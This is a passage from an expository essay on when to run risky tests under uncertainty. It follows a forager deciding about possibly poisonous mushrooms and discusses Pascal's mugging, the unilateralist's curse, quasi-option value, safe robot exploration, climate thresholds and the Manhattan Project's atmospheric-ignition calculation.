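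At the last figure, a one-in-five-million chance that a warning is true is enough to justify giving up a better breakfast. Almost any act could lead to disaster in some way that is at least that probable, so large enough stakes seem to rule out doing anything.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells a story in which huge stakes compel an act instead of forbidding one. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with more money. Pascal thinks there might be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would return with ten times the wallet's contents, and a much smaller chance that he would return with 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers happy days of life instead. Pascal gives one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has these powers and will use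 them to keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's expected gain is 100 − 1 = 99 days, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal can find out whether the mugger is honest only by paying him. Pascal also counts every extra happy day as equally good, without limit, so however much he doubts the mugger, the mugger can promise enough days to make paying seem worthwhile.

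Pascal gave a better reply earlier in the conversation, when he said that larger promises are harder to believe. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) notes that the mugger doesn't object to this. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who doesn't assign the same probability to every promise. He puts the probability of receiving x days of bliss at 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so the expected value of any promise, however large, is less than a millionth of a day of bliss.

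The mugger then brings in a boss, who says that 2ˣ other muggers are silently making the same promise. Pascal's expected gain is now infinite. He can choose a probability formula that falls faster, but the mugger asks what supports it apart from Pascal's wish to keep his wallet. The forager faces the same question. If she gave any loss L a probability of at most 0.01/L, her expected loss would never exceed 0.01, and large stakes alone could not stop her from eating. But she needs a reason to think disasters become rarer at that rate as they get bigger.

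Hiller and Hasan propose considering many possible muggers. Someone else might reward Pascal just as much for keeping his wallet, and he overlooks such possibilities only because nobody is there to describe them. If they are symmetric with the mugger's offer, he can discount the offer.

Their solution relies on the same cancelling as the plague story, which requires the two probabilities to be nearly equal when the stakes are large. For a gain of 0.1 and a loss of a million on either side, they may differ by no more than about one in ten million. That is plausible when neither story has any evidence behind it. A small amount of real evidence for one makes the probabilities too unequal to cancel, so the many-muggers reply does little against a warning that has some support.

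Bounded utility limits the stakes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an act that would raise the forager's reward by 0.1 can lower it by at most 0.9, so a warning with less than a 10% chance of being true is not enough reason to refuse it. If Pascal's utility had an upper limit of a million happy days, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of any reward would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a happy day to him.

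Small probabilities can still matter when utility is bounded. If the scale has to cover the survival of everyone on Earth, the improvement from a better breakfast may be only a ten-millionth of it, so a warning that the breakfast could kill everyone can be reason enough to skip it, even if the warning is very unlikely to be true. That seems right to me, because I would give up a slightly better meal to avoid even a small risk of killing everybody. A drawback of bounded utility is that each additional life saved must eventually count for less than the one before.

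Threats need a different answer. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, an online post, discusses a version in which the mugger threatens to torture simulated people unless he gets the wallet, and recommends committing in advance to ignore blackmail. This may discourage a mugger who would threaten only those who pay. It can't help the forager, because ignoring warnings doesn't make mushrooms less poisonous.

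### The price of a false warning

If the mushrooms are safe, the forager loses 0.1 a day for the rest of her life and never finds out. This may seem like a reason to test them at least once.

Cohen and colleagues report that a child who wondered whether he could fly worried that he "might be constantly incurring a huge opportunity cost". Suppose a life on the ground is worth 0.5, a life of flying 1, and a fatal fall 0. He should jump only if the probability that he can fly is above one half.

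Now suppose the probability that the child can fly is one in a million. If he can fly, he loses 0.5 a day for ever by staying on the ground, which is a huge total. But his expected loss from staying is only half a millionth a day, while if he jumps he will almost certainly lose everything. The break-even calculation already includes the possibility that the warning is false, so that possibility gives him no further reason to jump.

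If rewards were unbounded, his worry would be harder to dismiss. If flying were worth more than 500,000 a day, one chance in a million would justify the jump. The mugger's argument likewise relies on a reward large enough to outweigh its tiny probability.

False warnings matter more when there are many of them. Suppose a village avoids twenty foods, each with an independent 0.3 probability of being deadly. The villagers should expect about fourteen of their taboos to be pointless, but they are right to keep all twenty because they don't know which ones are pointless. If the gains from the foods add up, a botanist who could check all twenty is worth twenty times as much to the villagers as one who could check only one. A journey that is too long to make for one food may therefore be worth making for all twenty. In that case, the fourth premise fails for the taboos as a group, even though it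 holds for each one separately.

### When someone gains from the silence

A warning that nobody tests can be useful to whoever issued it. For example, a ruler gains if people believe a river can detect guilt. Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Steady State Learning and the Code of Hammurabi*, conclude that Hammurabi's law uses as much superstition as patient, rational learning allows.

Suppose the forager hears about the mushrooms from the baker, who sells more bread if she avoids them. He would warn her about every deadly kind, but also about eight in ten safe ones. His warning is therefore only 1.25 times as likely if the mushrooms are deadly as if they are safe. It raises the probability that they are deadly from 0.05 to about 0.06, which is well below 1/6, so she should eat them.

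The baker's greed makes his warning weaker evidence, but it is not evidence that the mushrooms are safe. If she already had good grounds for a 0.3 probability that they are deadly, his warning would raise it to about 0.35. She would be wrong to eat them because he is greedy. She would learn much more from his silence than from his warning, since he would never stay silent about a deadly kind.

If the baker believed his own warning, he would have good reason to welcome a safe check by the botanist, whose report would help his business. Trying to keep the botanist out of the village would be some evidence that he expects a different report.

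Pascal's mugger names the size of the reward only after hearing Pascal's odds, and he chooses it so that the expected value favours paying him. The number therefore depends on what Pascal said and is no evidence of what the mugger can deliver. The forager should be equally suspicious of a predicted disaster that gets worse each time she calls it improbable.

### When anyone can run the test for everyone

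If others can see what happens to the forager, the second premise may be true for her but false for her group. *Superstition and Rational Learning* acknowledges that people who drown in a river don't get to play again, and suggests thinking of each player as a family or a criminal gang, which keeps what its dead members learned. At p = 0.3, a family of three gains overall if one member tastes a mushroom, because the expected benefit to all three is 0.21 and the expected harm to the taster is 0.15. This calculation doesn't settle whether it is morally acceptable for the family to ask anyone to do it.

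The problem changes when one person's test endangers everybody. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same, and it took only one person who thought it was a good idea. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses cases in which several people can each take an action that affects them all. Each wants only the common good and acts if her own estimate of the action's value is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Because the estimates contain independent random errors, the more people there are, the further the most optimistic person's estimate is likely to be above the true value.

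In this model, the errors in people's estimates of an action's value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a person working alone has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or optimistic on average.

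The forager's mushrooms give a smaller version of the problem. Suppose four foragers share a cooking pot, and all four will eat whatever goes into it. Each smells the mushrooms independently. As before, nine in ten safe mushrooms and two in ten deadly ones smell sweet to a given person. The probability that the mushrooms are deadly is 0.3.

| Who decides | Chance of eating if deadly | Chance of eating if safe | Expected value for each |
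|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may cook them | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Anyone may cook them | 59% | 99.99% | 0.481 |
| One person decides for all | 20% | 90% | 0.533 |
| At least three must agree | 3% | 95% | 0.562 |
| All four must agree | 0.2% | 66% | 0.546 |

If any one of the four foragers may cook the mushrooms for the group, they are worse off than if they had no sense of smell and lived on bread. Smelling the mushrooms does no harm in itself, and it helps a forager who is alone. The group does worse because one member's favourable smell is enough to decide for everyone.

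A forager who smells something sweet can correct for this even if she can't talk to the others. Based on her own evidence, she would put the probability that the mushrooms are deadly at about 9%. But her decision matters only if none of the other three would cook them, which means none of them smelled anything sweet, and given that, the probability is 98%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend the same correction that careful bidders use at auctions. They calculate how large it should be when the true value is equally likely to be good or bad and varies about as much as the errors in people's estimates. With two people, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

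"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" notes that few people can calculate how to correct for a group's bias towards acting too often when any member can act alone. It therefore also proposes a moral rule, the principle of conformity, under which people should become less willing to act alone until the group no longer acts too often. They could do this by sharing their evidence, following existing laws or holding a vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, although people are unlikely to adopt that rule.

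In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. Their refusal to test therefore came with a plan for ending it. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

One person can also block a test alone. If all four foragers must agree before testing, they miss a third of the safe mushrooms. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the Norse myth in which everything in the world had to weep to free the god Baldr from the underworld, and one giantess refused. Letting anyone forbid a test guards against disaster, but it also lets the most pessimistic person decide.

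History seems to count against the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters started much of what people now call progress, and the online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against them. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) found it "embarrassing" that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church. They also worried that conformity would help groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel that any one member could break up.

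They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have made up for too much deference to authority. The earlier version adds that history may amount to one lucky bet on science that many people shared. Nobody could have recorded a test that killed everyone, so the absence of such a test from history is also weak evidence about how dangerous irreversible tests are.

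### Telling the two apart

The forager's refusal is reasonable if it meets the following conditions.

- Her probability rests on evidence that would have been less likely if the mushrooms were safe. Her own years of refusing don't count.
- She has looked for evidence of dangers in refusing, and has given it the same weight as evidence of dangers in eating.
- She estimated the harm without adjusting it to make the answer come out as refusal.
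- If others share the risk, she has considered what they know, whether she wants to run the test or to forbid it.
- She would accept a safe test that cost less than it was worth.

The last condition is the easiest to check. If she refuses to hear even a risk-free report from the botanist, the four premises can't be her reason. She might reply that people who ask about the mushrooms also die, but that is a warning about a different act and needs its own evidence. A superstition can spread this way from an act to every means of checking whether the act is dangerous.

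A forager can meet these conditions and still be wrong about the mushrooms. If her 0.3 probability that they are poisonous is accurate, seven in ten foragers in her position are avoiding good food, and someone who avoids the same mushrooms out of superstition will be right three times in ten.

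## Does waiting or proceeding in small steps make a test worthwhile?

So far the forager could only choose between a whole mushroom and bread at breakfast. She could also wait for news about the mushrooms, or start with a nibble. Waiting helps only if the news will come without her eating a mushroom. Starting small helps only if a smaller step does less harm, or if a warning sign appears before the harm becomes serious.

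### News that comes anyway

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Economists developed the idea to analyse decisions about wild land, where development such as a mine can't be undone. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced it, and Claude Henry published a version in the same year.

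Suppose that developing a piece of land brings a gain of 1 this year. Its later effect will be either +4 or −6, with equal probability, and everyone will know which by next year.

| Plan | If the later effect is +4 | If the later effect is −6 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Never develop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then develop without any news | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Wait for the news, then choose | 4 | 0 | 2 |

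A planner who waits gives up the first year's gain but can leave the land undeveloped if the news is bad. The quasi-option value is how much the news adds to the value of land that is still undeveloped, here 2 − 0 = 2.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat quasi-option value as a correction for planners who forget that news is coming. Suppose the first year's gain is 2 instead of 1. A forgetful planner values developing now at 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and leaving the land alone at 0, so he develops. But waiting for the news is worth 2. If he charges development a notional tax of 2, the quasi-option value, its worth falls from 1 to −1, and he correctly leaves the land alone.

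Developing now can be better than waiting even when quasi-option value is positive. If the first year's gain is 4, developing now is worth 3 and waiting is still worth 2. The quasi-option value is 2 as before, but the net benefit of waiting is −1. Fisher and Hanemann argue that A. M. Freeman confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting when he claimed that quasi-option value could be negative. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) also distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the whole decision. With a first-year gain of 4, a planner who chooses well develops at once, so the news is worth nothing to him.

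The forager can use the same reasoning if she expects the botanist. At p = 0.1, she would eat a mushroom today, for an expected value of 0.54. If she lives on bread until he arrives and then follows his advice, her life from that day on is worth 0.59. At γ = 0.99, she should wait for him if he will come within 80 days. She should wait ten days for a botanist who may not come if the probability that he will is above about 8.5%. At p = 0.3, she loses nothing by waiting, because she would be eating bread anyway.

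### News that comes only from acting

If nobody is coming, the forager will learn nothing by waiting. Freeman examined this kind of case, and so did Miller and Lad (1984) in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. Fisher and Hanemann call it dependent learning, because the information depends on developing the land. They agree that it strengthens the case for developing at least some of the land.

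In the land example, waiting is then worth 0, since next year's planner will know no more than this year's. A safe pilot project that revealed the later effect would be worth 2 minus its cost. How much it costs depends partly on how much land it needs. If the planner develops a fraction x of the land, he gains x this year and loses 6x later if the effect is bad. If the effect is good, he develops the rest and gets the full 4. The pilot is therefore worth

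x + 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6x = 2 − 2x.

A pilot on a tenth of the land is worth 1.8, and one on half of it is worth 1. If he has to develop all the land to learn anything, the pilot is worth 0, the same as developing without testing first.

Freeman assumed that any development would reveal everything, which favours the smallest possible pilot. Fisher and Hanemann reply that the best size depends on how much information each extra bit of development produces. If the chance of a clear answer equals the fraction of land developed, a tiny pilot will almost certainly reveal nothing. The planner does best by developing half the land, which gives an expected value of 0.5.

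In all these cases, a smaller pilot does less harm. But suppose a pilot of any size may let a pest escape, which would end the project and cause a loss of 40. If the probability of an escape is r, the pilot is worth 2(1 − r) − 40r, which is positive only if r is below 2/42, or about 4.8%. At a risk of 1% the pilot is worth 1.58, and at 10% it is worth −2.2. The pilot is now a risky test, and its threshold has the same form as the forager's break-even probability.

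Fisher and Hanemann think dependent learning is less common than it looks. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But we can usually study what development would destroy without developing anything. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal properties of a valley's plants without building there. Before accepting that we can learn something only by doing something dangerous, we should check that it is what we need to know. The forager can learn how much she would enjoy the mushroom only by eating it, but she is worried about whether it is poisonous, which she may be able to learn another way.

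### The price of surviving

Suppose a forager thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a warning is true, and the warning is that one mushroom in ten kills. If it is true, she has an 88% chance of dying within 20 mushrooms, so before she starts, her overall chance of dying is 0.3 × 0.88, or about 26%. If she survives all 20, the probability that the warning is true falls to about 0.05, and the risk she took to learn this may seem small to her.

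A smaller risk per mushroom would not lower this price. Before a test, an agent's possible posterior probabilities must average out to her prior, as the bettor's 0.8 and 0.4 averaged out to 0.6. The forager's trials can end in two ways. With probability d she dies, which proves the warning true, and otherwise she survives with some lower probability q. So d + (1 − d)q = p, which gives

d = (p − q)/(1 − q).

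The risk per mushroom does not appear in this formula. It affects only how many mushrooms she has to eat.

| Warning falls from 0.3 to | Chance of dying on the way | Mushrooms needed if one in ten kills | Mushrooms needed if one in a hundred kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% | about 5 | about 54 |
| 0.1 | 22% | about 13 | about 134 |
| 0.05 | 26% | about 20 | about 209 |
| 0.01 | 29% | about 36 | about 373 |

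The forager can gain reassurance only by accepting the chance of death in the second column. Spreading the danger over more trials does postpone it, which may matter to an agent who discounts the future. If one mushroom in a hundred kills and γ = 0.99, a life of eating them is worth about 0.30 even if the warning is true. The break-even probability then rises to 0.33, so she should start eating at p = 0.3. If she is more patient, with γ = 0.999, the break-even probability falls back to 0.18 and she should not start.

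### Breakdowns that leave a way out

Engineers learn about new equipment by running it and seeing whether it fails. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) models this as a choice between a familiar machine with a known running cost and a new machine that may be reliable or unreliable. In the paper's example, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

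In the simplest version, a reliable machine never breaks down, so the first breakdown proves the machine is unreliable. Until then, each day makes the user slightly more confident that it is reliable. The best plan is to keep using the machine until it fails and then switch back for good.

Suppose the familiar machine costs 1 a year. An unreliable new machine breaks down on average once every two years, and each breakdown costs 4, so it costs 2 a year on average. A user who considers only current costs should try the new machine if the probability that it is unreliable is below one half.

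A user who looks ahead should be bolder, because she will pay for at most one breakdown. Let λ be the breakdown rate of an unreliable machine (0.5 a year), k the cost of a breakdown, c the yearly cost of the familiar machine and r the yearly discount rate. A single payment of k is equivalent to paying rk every year for ever. After a breakdown, the user therefore faces the equivalent of rk + c a year. The wait for the first breakdown shrinks the weight of that cost to λ/(r + λ). Trying the machine is worthwhile if p × λ/(r + λ) × (rk + c) is less than c, which gives Keller and Rady's cutoff for a single user:

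p* = (r + λ)c / [λ(rk + c)].

At a discount rate of 10%, the cutoff is 0.86. If the machine then runs for five years without a breakdown, the probability that it is unreliable falls from 0.86 to 0.33.

The user can be this bold because they can go back to the familiar machine. If a breakdown instead ruined the user, leaving them with a cost of 10 a year forever, the same calculation with 10 in place of rk + c would give much lower cutoffs.

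| Discount rate | Cutoff if a breakdown costs 4 once | Cutoff if a breakdown costs 10 a year for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Patience moves the two cutoffs in opposite directions. It makes a user more willing to run a test she can recover from, as in the mushroom example, but more cautious if a breakdown would ruin her, because she gives more weight to the years of ruin.

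Keller and Rady also study several users who watch one another's machines. Two users who cooperate should keep experimenting up to a probability of 0.92 in the first case, because both learn from a breakdown on either machine. Users who each consider only their own interests may, over a range of fairly pessimistic beliefs, turn down a free signal that would shift their beliefs only slightly. The signal would help each of them choose, but it would also change how much the others experiment, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

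### When a smaller step is safer

Proceeding in small steps can help if each step limits the harm a mistake can do, but splitting a danger into many small chances of the same disaster doesn't help much. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice learning to fly a radio-controlled helicopter. He spins up the blades until it barely lifts off, then puts it straight back down. He repeats this, going a little higher and trying out the controls, but stays low enough that the helicopter will land safely if he shuts it down. He is as likely as anyone to make mistakes early on, but at that height they do little damage.

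The forager could do the same if a nibble of a deadly mushroom would only make her ill for a day. The nibble would then be worth about 0.068 to her, almost as much as the botanist's report, while eating a whole mushroom is worth −0.08.

Small steps help only if a nibble is too small to kill her but large enough to make her ill. If the poison builds up in her body without causing symptoms, each nibble will seem harmless, and she can reach a fatal dose without warning. A warning can also come too late. If symptoms take three days to appear and she eats a nibble every day, she will have eaten two more before the first one makes her ill. So small steps may also require waiting, in this case at least three days between nibbles.

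### Testing the ice

A more general method needs a measure of safety that changes gradually. Suppose the forager wants to walk out onto a frozen lake. She can drill a hole where she stands to find out how much thicker the ice is than the minimum that will hold her. She knows that the thickness changes by at most 2 centimetres per metre.

At the shore, she has 1 centimetre of ice to spare. Even if the ice thins as fast as it can, it will hold her for 0.5 metres. She walks that far, drills again and finds 0.6 centimetres to spare, enough for another 0.3 metres. At 0.8 metres she has 0.2 centimetres to spare, so she can go on to 0.9 metres. Her steps get shorter as the ice gets thinner. If she finds nothing to spare at 0.9 metres, she stops.

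*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) turns this idea into a robot algorithm called SafeMDP, which repeats the following steps.

1. Start from a set of places that the robot already knows to be safe.

2. Use the readings so far to calculate a range of plausible safety values for every place. For this, SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby places tend to have similar values and the uncertainty grows with distance from the readings.

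3. Add each place that is close enough to a safe one to pass the test on the ice, using the lowest plausible value instead of the reading itself. If the forager's drill could be wrong by 0.1 centimetres, her first reading would take her only 0.45 metres.

4. Remove any place that the robot can't reach from the safe set, or from which it has no safe route back.

5. Among the places that remain, consider those where a good reading could extend the safe set. Go to the one with the most uncertain value, by the shortest safe route, and take a reading there. Stop when no such place has much uncertainty left.

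Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the robot will never enter an unsafe place and will map everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, in a finite number of readings. The guarantee covers the whole expedition, which matters because small risks at each step can add up to a large one.

A simulated test of SafeMDP used height maps of a patch of Mars 120 metres long and 70 metres wide. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety limit was set at 25. The patch contained a hill too steep for the rover and a crater that it could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach without trying a slope that was too steep or entering the crater. A version that checked slopes but not whether there was a way back soon got stuck. Another version ignored the slope limit, crossed the edge of the crater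 and attempted an unsafe move. A third version, which did not look for places likely to expand the area known to be safe, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the patch.

Turchetta and colleagues ran the simulation with less cautious settings than the theorem requires, because a guarantee for the whole trip makes the rover very conservative. They fixed the width of the plausible ranges at a constant value and tuned the model to the terrain. The experiment shows that the method can work in practice, but it doesn't test the version with the guarantee.

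Researchers have since studied related problems. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) is about safely learning how a system responds to control when chance also affects it, and it cites work on nonlinear systems and on conditions that change over time. Changing conditions matter on a lake, where the morning's readings may be useless by the afternoon.

The forager still needs to know, from outside the method, where she can safely start and how fast the ice can thin. If the true limit is 4 centimetres per metre instead of 2, the ice half a metre from the shore may be a centimetre too thin to hold her. Drilling where the ice thins gradually can't rule out the higher limit, because the ice may thin faster further on. She will also never learn about good ice beyond a strip of thin ice, so the probability that a warning about the far shore is true won't change while she follows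 the method.

The method is harder to apply to mushrooms. She can use the amount eaten as a distance if the harm grows steadily with the dose. She can use resemblance only if she already knows that mushrooms that look alike are about equally poisonous.

### A way back she can find

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. They call a plan safe at level 0.95, for example, if an agent that followed it until called back would then have at least a 95% chance of getting home. This definition rules out most plans that lead into traps, and it can be used in environments that contain them.

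The forager must know how to get back, as well as that she can. Suppose she can climb down into a valley with two paths out. One leads home and the other ends in a fatal fall, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the path home. She is certain that a way home exists, but if she has to choose blindly, she has only a 50% chance of finding it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that works well enough across all the possibilities she takes seriously.

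Average probabilities can also mislead her. Suppose the only way out of a cave is a door that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. If she treats every push as a new 50% chance, she will think that ten pushes give her a 99.9% chance of getting out. Her real chance is 50%, because if the first push fails, the others will too.

Moldovan and Abbeel also object to permanently labelling places or acts as safe. Crossing a rotten bridge once may be an acceptable risk, but crossing it every day would almost certainly end in a fall. Safety therefore has to be judged for the whole plan, including how often it repeats each act.

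Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. Their algorithm instead uses a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Every plan the algorithm accepts is safe, but it may also reject some safe plans, so the agent may explore less than it safely could.

### Sudden thresholds

The ice may end abruptly instead of thinning gradually. Suppose it has a steady centimetre to spare up to a hidden crack 1.2 metres from the shore. The forager drills at the shore, at half a metre and at one metre, and gets a reading of 1 each time. By her rule, the ice is safe as far as 1.5 metres, so she walks into the crack. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee safety without some prior knowledge of how safety varies, and give a sudden jump as an example.

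When she knows there is a crack somewhere, surviving one step doesn't even make the next seem safer, the way it did with the mushrooms. Suppose the crack is equally likely to be anywhere in the first ten metres. The first metre carries a 10% risk. If she crosses it safely, the crack must be in one of the other nine, so the risk for the second metre is about 11%. After eight safe metres, the risk for the ninth is 50%.

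Taking shorter steps doesn't help either. Three metres carry a 30% risk whether she crosses them in one slide or thirty shuffles. What matters is how far she goes. Suppose the fishing improves by 1 for each metre she walks, and falling in would cost her that gain and 5 more. If she plans to walk x metres, her expected value is

x(1 − x/10) − 5x/10,

which is highest at 2.5 metres, where she has a 25% chance of falling in. She can settle on this distance before she leaves the shore, because a safe walk to that point gives her no reason to change it.

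A similar problem arises in climate policy, because warming may trigger abrupt and irreversible changes at temperatures nobody knows in advance. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, model a policymaker who learns about where such a threshold lies by seeing how the climate responds in each period. In their simulations, the possibility of crossing a threshold makes the best carbon tax rise more steeply over time and lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. The policymaker limits total warming rather than relying on small temperature increases to reveal the threshold safely.

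After crossing the threshold in this model, the policymaker can still respond to the changed climate, and the harm from crossing depends on how she does so. The forager under the ice cannot respond. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) includes three thresholds, and crossing any one of them can change the probability of crossing the others. A temperature that was safe before the first crossing may therefore not be safe after it.

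Small steps become useful again if there are warning signs before the threshold. Suppose the ice always creaks within half a metre of a crack. If the forager's steps are shorter than that, she will hear the creak and can turn back. With two-metre steps, she has only a one-in-four chance of landing on the creaking strip before she reaches the crack. If instead one crack in five is silent, even the shortest steps leave her with a 20% chance of falling into the first one she meets. She can't safely learn on this lake how reliable the creaking is, because a silent crack would drown her, so she would need records from other lakes.

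## Can a danger be studied without performing the dangerous act?

Evidence about a dangerous act can come from anything safe to observe that is correlated with the act's outcome. The forager could use records from other lakes to learn how often ice cracks without creaking. To learn about the mushrooms, she could smell them, ask a botanist, look for dead animals nearby, or feed one to a pig. If gathering such evidence has no downside, Good's theorem applies again, and she can't expect to do worse by gathering it.

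The check has to be safe even if the warning is true. If the mushrooms might poison anyone who touches them, carrying one to the botanist is itself a risky test.

### What a safe report is worth

Most safe evidence has a price, and the most the forager should pay for a report depends on what she would do without it.

If p is above the break-even probability of 1/6, she would live on bread, and a perfect report is worth (1 − p)(b − s), as before. If p is below 1/6, she would eat the mushrooms. The report then helps her only if they are deadly, so it is worth p(s − h).

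| Probability that the mushrooms are deadly | Without a report | Most she should pay | In days of bread, paid now (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Eat | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Eat | 0.05 | 10 |
| 1/6 | Either | 0.083 | about 17 |
| 0.3 | Bread | 0.07 | 14 |
| 0.5 | Bread | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.9 | Bread | 0.01 | 2 |

The report is most valuable at the break-even probability. A forager who is already nearly sure whether the mushrooms are safe should give up little for it, because it probably won't change what she does. However terrible the possible harm, she should never give up more than 0.1 for the report, because she can avoid the harm without it by eating bread, and safe mushrooms are only 0.1 better than bread.

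Now suppose the botanist is right with probability r, whether the mushrooms are safe or deadly. At p = 0.3, she will eat if he says they are safe. She gains 0.1 if he is right about safe mushrooms and loses 0.5 if he is wrong about deadly ones, so his report is worth

0.7 × r × 0.1 − 0.3 × (1 − r) × 0.5 = 0.22r − 0.15.

At p = 0.1, a similar calculation gives 0.14r − 0.09. If either result is negative, she should ignore him, and his report is worth nothing.

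| Reliability of the report | Most she should pay at p = 0.1 | Most she should pay at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| 95% | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 90% | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| 80% | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| 70% | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

The botanist's advice becomes worthless to her well before his accuracy falls to that of a guess. At p = 0.3, he has to be right more than 68% of the time for his advice to get her to eat. The same calculation applies to the pig, with r as the chance that pigs and people react alike.

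The two kinds of error don't reduce the value of a botanist's advice equally. At p = 0.3, advice from a botanist who recognises every deadly mushroom but calls half the safe ones deadly is worth 0.035 to her. The advice is worth nothing if he instead recognises every safe mushroom but calls half the deadly ones safe, because she should stay with bread even after he says "safe".

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

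Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that a fission bomb might start a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran part of the bomb project. They discussed the hydrogen in the oceans as well as the nitrogen in the air, according to Compton's later account, retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

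Exploding a nuclear bomb to find out whether it would ignite the atmosphere would have put everyone at risk. But the answer depended on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse and how fast hot air loses energy, and physicists could study both without a bomb. Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report in August 1946. The report came after the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, so it may not match what the physicists had worked out before the test.

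The calculation compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose.

1. Energy gained. Nobody had measured how often two nitrogen nuclei react when they collide. The three physicists made the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, so they supposed that every collision causes a reaction and that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). This gave each nucleus an effective target area of 2 barns, a barn being 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. When experimenters had fired neutrons at nitrogen, the target area had peaked at around an eighth of a barn.

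2. Energy lost. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without heating the air nearby.

3. The comparison. The losses exceed the gains at every temperature, so the burning air cools faster than it can ignite its surroundings. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the safety factor, is lowest just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 100 billion degrees. There it is about 1.6.

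That margin is narrow, because the energy gained is proportional to the target area. If the true area were 60% larger than assumed, this kind of radiation alone would not stop the reaction at that temperature. The physicists thought their assumption was already extravagant, but they had no measurement of the area.

A much wider margin came from the difficulty of heating enough air. In a small fireball, the particles the reactions produce would escape before they could heat anything. To keep enough of them in, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV. This would take about 1,500 tonnes of fission fuel, even if all of it burned and all the energy went into the air. That much fuel would release as much energy as nearly 30,000 megatons of TNT, about 2,000 times the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954.

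Radiation escaping from so large a fireball would also collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy. The report's summary concludes that, with this extra loss, a chain reaction in air is impossible. Its last paragraph is more guarded and recommends further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

### Trials that nature has already run

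Nothing like a nuclear explosion had ever happened in the atmosphere, so the physicists had to calculate its effects. Sometimes the dangerous event has already occurred many times in nature, and researchers have to find out what happened.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. In some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, these collisions could create microscopic black holes, which physicists expect would evaporate within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if a black hole didn't evaporate, but settled inside the Earth and began to absorb it.

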